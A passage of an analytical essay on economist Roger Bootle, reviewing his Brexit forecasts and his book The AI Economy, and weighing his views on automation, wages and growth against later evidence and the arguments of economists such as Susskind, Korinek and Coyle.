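But that forecast covered only the immediate effects of the vote. Britain left the EU in January 2020 and its single market at the end of that year, and most later estimates show a loss. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, assumed in 2020 that Brexit would eventually leave productivity about 4% lower than it would otherwise have been. Wren-Lewis (2026), in *What is wrong with Boring Budgets?*, sees "no doubt" that Brexit has significantly reduced growth and productivity. The 15 years are not yet over, but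 Britain would need a sharp reversal to reach the promised 7%.

Supporters of Brexit can answer that the pandemic and two energy shocks make its effect hard to measure, and that British governments made little use of their new freedom to cut tariffs and regulation. Bootle had told the MPs that Britain could gain considerably "provided that we follow the right policies". This condition makes his prediction hard to disprove, because he can blame any disappointing results on the policies. But according to the publisher's description, Bootle (2026) does ask in *The Trouble With Europe* why the benefits have fallen short of expectations.

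Bootle told the IEA that he did not expect a major fall in trade with the EU even without a deal, because most tariffs would be low. His biggest worry was that the EU would use regulations to keep British goods out, but he thought a comprehensive free trade agreement would largely prevent this. Britain got a tariff-free agreement, yet its exporters still faced customs forms and food safety checks, and its goods exports to the EU remained below their 2019 level after adjusting for inflation. Critics blame the new barriers, while supporters point out that goods exports to the rest of the world were also weak and that services exports grew.

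The British government now wants to remove some of these barriers. In October 2026, Prospect's *RIP Euroscepticism* reported that Britain and the EU were expected to sign an agricultural agreement at a summit in November, and that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, would then consider closer relations more broadly.

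## How he came to write about artificial intelligence

*The AI Economy* (Bootle, 2019) went on sale in September 2019, two years after the Brexit edition of Bootle's book on Europe. In a City A.M. review quoted by the bookseller WOB, Jess Clarke noted that Bootle admits straight away that AI was a new topic to him.

In a 2022 magazine article, *The Economist Roger Bootle*, Bootle explained why he wrote about AI. Before the pandemic, he recalled, the media were obsessed with robots and AI, and most people argued that everyone would lose their jobs. He read the literature, found that non-economists had written most of it, and concluded that they had "their economics upside down". He thought it was time for an economist to take on the subject. He gave this account about three years after the book came out, so he may have made the story neater than it was.

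Economists had not ignored the subject, though. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, helped to start the scare in 2013 when he and the computer scientist Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published a formal theory in 2018 of how automation removes some tasks from workers while new ones appear. Bootle's contribution was to write for general readers, and he drew on the world he knew. SPE's *The AI Economy*, a review for the Society of Professional Economists, names three people he consulted, all from economics or the City. (The reviewer was picking out familiar names, so he may have asked computer scientists too.)

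### The Industrial Revolution as a yardstick

The first chapter of *The AI Economy* is economic history. Writers on AI use "the Singularity" for the moment when machines overtake human intelligence and begin to improve themselves. Bootle replies that if any event in economic history deserves the name, it is the Industrial Revolution, and he measures AI against it. The comparison makes sense if AI is what economists call a general purpose technology, one that changes many industries, as steam power did. Better bread ovens, an example from Kishtainy (2025) in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, don't qualify because they help only bakers.

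Bootle took his figures for world output per head from the economist Brad DeLong. They convert into yearly rates as follows:

yearly growth = (output per head at the end ÷ output per head at the start)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

| Period | Rise in world output per head | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 to 1800 | Doubled | 0.04% |
| 1800 to 1900 | Almost three and a half times | 1.3% |
| 1800 to 2000 | More than thirty times | 1.7% |

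Over a 70-year life, average output would have risen by less than 3% at a growth rate of 0.04% a year, and more than tripled at 1.7%.

Bootle calls the early data "pretty dodgy". The thirtyfold rise is also on the high side, because DeLong makes a large allowance for goods that did not exist in 1800. Angus Maddison's more conventional estimates show a roughly ninefold rise between 1820 and 2000, or 1.2% a year. Both sets of figures show that growth took off.

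Bootle then asks why earlier inventions, such as farming and the wheel, had done so little for living standards. He offers four explanations and does not choose between them. Change may have been too slow, since farming began around 10,000 BCE and took so long to spread that little changed from year to year. Ancient societies may have saved too little to pay for new tools, because they spent their surplus on priests and monuments and lost much of their capital in wars. Population growth also offset much of the growth in output. In the sixteenth century, world output grew by about 0.3% a year and population by 0.2%, so output per person grew by only 0.1%.

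His other explanation is the most relevant to AI. When farming became more productive, the workers it no longer needed had no other productive work, so they became temple attendants, pyramid builders and servants. Bootle cites the anthropologist James Scott, who suggests that most people became poorer. Pessimists fear that AI will likewise raise output but leave displaced workers with nothing useful to do, so Bootle's history contains a precedent for their view as well as for his.

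Bootle warns people who are gloomy about robots that they "had better be right" if they want to keep their reputations. His example is Thomas Malthus, the clergyman and economist who argued in 1798 that population would always outrun the food supply. British output per head has risen by more than 1,300% since then.

But Malthus was largely right about the past. Bootle's own figures for the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries show that population growth absorbed most of the growth in output. Malthus went wrong by expecting this to continue just as it was ending. Bootle expects AI to follow the pattern of the last two centuries, so he could be making the same mistake.

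### What he expected from AI

Bootle thought AI would destroy many jobs and create others, as earlier machines had. His most general argument was comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in whatever they are least bad at, even if someone else is better at everything. In *A Brexiteer among the bots*, a 2019 review for Forbes, Calum Chace quotes him as saying that humans will always have some comparative advantage "unless and until robots can produce and reproduce themselves costlessly".

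Suppose a robot can write 10 reports or pack 100 parcels in an hour, while a person can write one report or pack 20 parcels. The robot is better at both, but it gives up a tenth of a report for every parcel it packs, while the person gives up only a twentieth. If robots are scarce, they should write the reports and people should pack the parcels.

Comparative advantage gives people something to do, but it does not ensure that they can live on the pay. A robot could pack the 20 parcels a person packs in an hour in a fifth of the time, so no employer will pay the person more than a fifth of what a robot costs per hour. If a robot costs £60 an hour, the person can earn up to £12. If the cost falls to £1, the most they can earn is 20p. Bootle admitted that pay might be "appallingly low" and that the state might have to intervene.

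His optimism therefore depended on a stronger claim, that people would remain better than machines at many things, including manual dexterity, emotional intelligence, creativity, flexibility and humanity. In the 2022 article he said robots could not plump a cushion or tie a shoelace, and he rejected the idea that the brain is a computer made of meat. In *Don't Fear the Robots* (Bootle, 2019), written for the restaurant group Boisdale, he said he believed AI would never match the flexibility, intuition and creativity of the human mind.

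He also thought people would prefer to deal with other people. No patient, he said, would calmly accept a robotic voice telling them they needed a leg cut off, and if Boisdale put a robot behind the bar, soon all the customers would be robots too. This is a better argument than the one about shoelaces, because it could hold however far technology advances. But it applies to fewer jobs, since hardly anyone cares who processes an invoice. Bootle largely accepted this in 2022, when he expected AI to replace clerical and administrative workers and to take over basic accounting and legal services. He thought demand for workers at the bottom of the labour market would hold up.

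Bootle was much more optimistic about AI's effect on growth than about its abilities. According to getAbstract's *The AI Economy*, he expected it to raise GDP and living standards faster than anything in almost 50 years, since the post-war boom ended in 1973. But he also wrote in Finito World's *Roger Bootle on AI interviews and why he prefers interviewing in person* that AI would change people's lives far less than enthusiasts claim. Both could be true if AI mostly made existing work cheaper, but growth on that scale would change people's lives greatly.

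Bootle thought people would take some of the productivity gains as leisure, and that three-day weekends would become normal. Cutting the working week from five days to four without losing output requires workers to produce 25% more per hour. If productivity grew by 1.5% a year, that would take fifteen years, provided workers took all of the gain as time off rather than higher pay.

According to the SPE review, Bootle leaned towards the view that AI is another industrial revolution in its effect on inequality. Earlier industrial revolutions changed the distribution of income sharply but eventually spread prosperity widely. He opposed a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone whether or not they work, because he worried that even a small one would reduce the incentive to work. That objection assumes there are jobs worth having, so it is much weaker if wages have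 become as low as he admitted they might.

In the epilogue he considered what would happen if the Singularity arrived. The SPE reviewer concluded from it that the economic consequences would probably be bleak and the ethical ones very complicated. But Bootle did not think the Singularity was inevitable, because humans feel as well as think, and he doubted that robots could become conscious. He also thought that nuclear war, climate change or an asteroid was much more likely to destroy humanity first.

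### Reviews

*The AI Economy* won gold in the Business Technology category of the 2020 Axiom Business Book Awards, according to BookFrontier. Mark Littlewood, then head of the Institute of Economic Affairs, praised its optimism in The Times. In the Financial Times, Martin Wolf noted its arguments that AI's economic effects may be more like those of earlier technologies than many suppose, that change may not come very fast, and that governments should probably adjust policy piecemeal. He added that "we need to hear his arguments". Jane Fuller of Financial World expected the book to annoy technophiles, partly because it had so little technical detail.

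The publisher also quotes Chace's description of the book as "well-researched, enjoyable and thoughtful", but leaves out the rest of his review. Chace, who appears in the book as one of the "AI visionaries", takes the idea of mass technological unemployment seriously and thought Bootle had set out to dismiss it. Bootle had argued that exponential growth always levels off. Chace replied that everyone knows this, and that the question is when. By his count, computing power had doubled 36 times in 54 years under Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years or less.

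Chace also found factual mistakes. The most damaging was Bootle's claim that chess computers still play better with human help, which had not been true for several years. Optimists liked this example because it suggested that people would remain useful alongside better machines.

Some of Bootle's other evidence was old even in 2019. Blinkist's commercial summary of *The AI Economy* cites a Google project that needed 16,000 computers to identify a cat in YouTube images as an example of how limited progress had been. Google did this in 2012, and researchers considered it a success because nobody had told the system what a cat was. By 2015, programs were making fewer mistakes than a human on a standard test of image recognition.

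Bootle did better on self-driving cars, which he called a bubble, though Chace thought he was probably very wrong. Bootle was right to warn investors, since Uber, Ford and General Motors later abandoned their robotaxi projects after spending billions of dollars. But he was too pessimistic about the technology, as Waymo's driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

### The argument since ChatGPT

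OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after Bootle had published *The AI Economy* and explained why he wrote it. He has discussed AI in his newspaper column since then, but little of this is easy to find, so it is unclear how far he has changed his mind.

His list of human strengths now looks out of date. In *Economics and Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Daniel Susskind (2026) says ChatGPT can answer questions on almost anything, often as well as a person or better. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, enough for a gold medal. The problems need original ideas as well as calculation, so this result is hard to reconcile with the belief that AI would never match human creativity. Google DeepMind showed a robot tying shoelaces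 in 2024, although a robot that can do this in a laboratory may still be useless in most homes.

The economic effects have been much smaller so far. Jason Furman, once President Obama's chief economist, wrote in "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (November 2026) that the signs of productivity gains from AI are "debatable and not large". Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics, Bootle's old firm, is more positive. On the firm's podcast, *The Weekly Briefing*, she treats recent American productivity gains as evidence of AI's impact.

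Forecasters disagree about how much AI will raise productivity growth. In *Chapter 2*, Capital Economics expects generative AI to add about 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade or two in countries that fully embrace it, mostly in the late 2020s and 2030s. Twenty years of that would leave output per worker about 35% higher than otherwise. According to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025), Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility expects a boost of up to 0.8 points within ten years and calls that estimate highly uncertain.

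Others doubt that AI will raise GDP much. Frey, who had helped start the scare about jobs, told Partridge (2026), in *Carl Benedikt Frey*, that new technology does not necessarily raise productivity. In *AI will not supercharge GDP*, Adair Turner (2025), a former head of Britain's financial regulator, recalls that Cisco's chief executive predicted in 2000 that the internet would make up half of GDP by 2010. Turner thinks much of the benefit of AI will be consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, which GDP leaves out.

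AI has not caused mass unemployment either. Young people's job prospects have worsened in many countries, but Capital Economics' *AI and macro outlook* points out that, up to June 2025, youth unemployment had risen most in Canada and some European countries, including France, which were not leading the AI boom. This is evidence against some commentators' view that AI is to blame, though models have improved a great deal since then. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs without eliminating the jobs.

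All this is compatible with Bootle's view that AI resembles earlier technologies, but it is weak evidence for that view. Steam took more than a century to transform the world. Someone who expects AI to make most workers redundant in the 2040s would also expect little unemployment from it four years after ChatGPT.

The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle makes a better case for the comparison in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). Printing put scribes out of work and electricity did the same to lamplighters, yet printing is now 0.5% of British GDP and electricity generation about 2%. A technology that transforms the economy becomes so cheap that people spend most of their money on other things. In the mid-nineteenth century people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light, compared with less than half a second by the late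 twentieth. Coyle expects AI to become cheap in the same way and value to shift towards human relationships, which is close to Bootle's point about the barman.

But this helps workers only if people are still needed to produce the other things. In another Gresham lecture, *A World Without Work* (Susskind, 2026), Susskind explains why they may not be. New machines replace workers at some tasks and increase the demand for them at others. When power looms made cloth cheaper, for instance, people bought more of it, and the mills needed more workers to mind the looms and sell the cloth. Past pessimists were wrong because they noticed the lost jobs but overlooked the extra demand for workers. However, if machines can also mind the looms and sell the cloth, the extra demand for cloth creates work for more machines instead. Susskind thinks there may eventually be too few jobs for everyone, though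 he doesn't consider this inevitable.

In slides published by the Bank of England, Anton Korinek, an economist who studies advanced AI, explains the difference in terms of scarcity. In the industrial age, factory owners could build more machines but not more workers. Each worker had more machinery to work with and became more valuable, so wages rose. If AI can do the work of people, companies can produce labour too, and wages no longer have to rise.

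Bootle himself had allowed for this case when he wrote "unless and until robots can produce and reproduce themselves", so Susskind and Korinek are not making a basic error in economics. They disagree with him mainly about what machines will be able to do. Economists have no special authority on that question, and it is the one on which his predictions have been least accurate.

Speed matters as well. If people work for about 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, one fortieth of an occupation's original workers retire each year. Employers can therefore halve the occupation in 20 years without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who leave. To halve it in five, they would have to shed a tenth of the original workers every year, four times as many as retire. The Irish Times' *The speed at which AI might reduce demand for labour could leave* (2026) warns that a fall that fast could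 leave society in a precarious position. Bootle expected slower change, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. He also acknowledges that the Industrial Revolution, his own precedent, took decades to raise ordinary people's living standards, so AI could follow the same course and still leave a generation of workers worse off.
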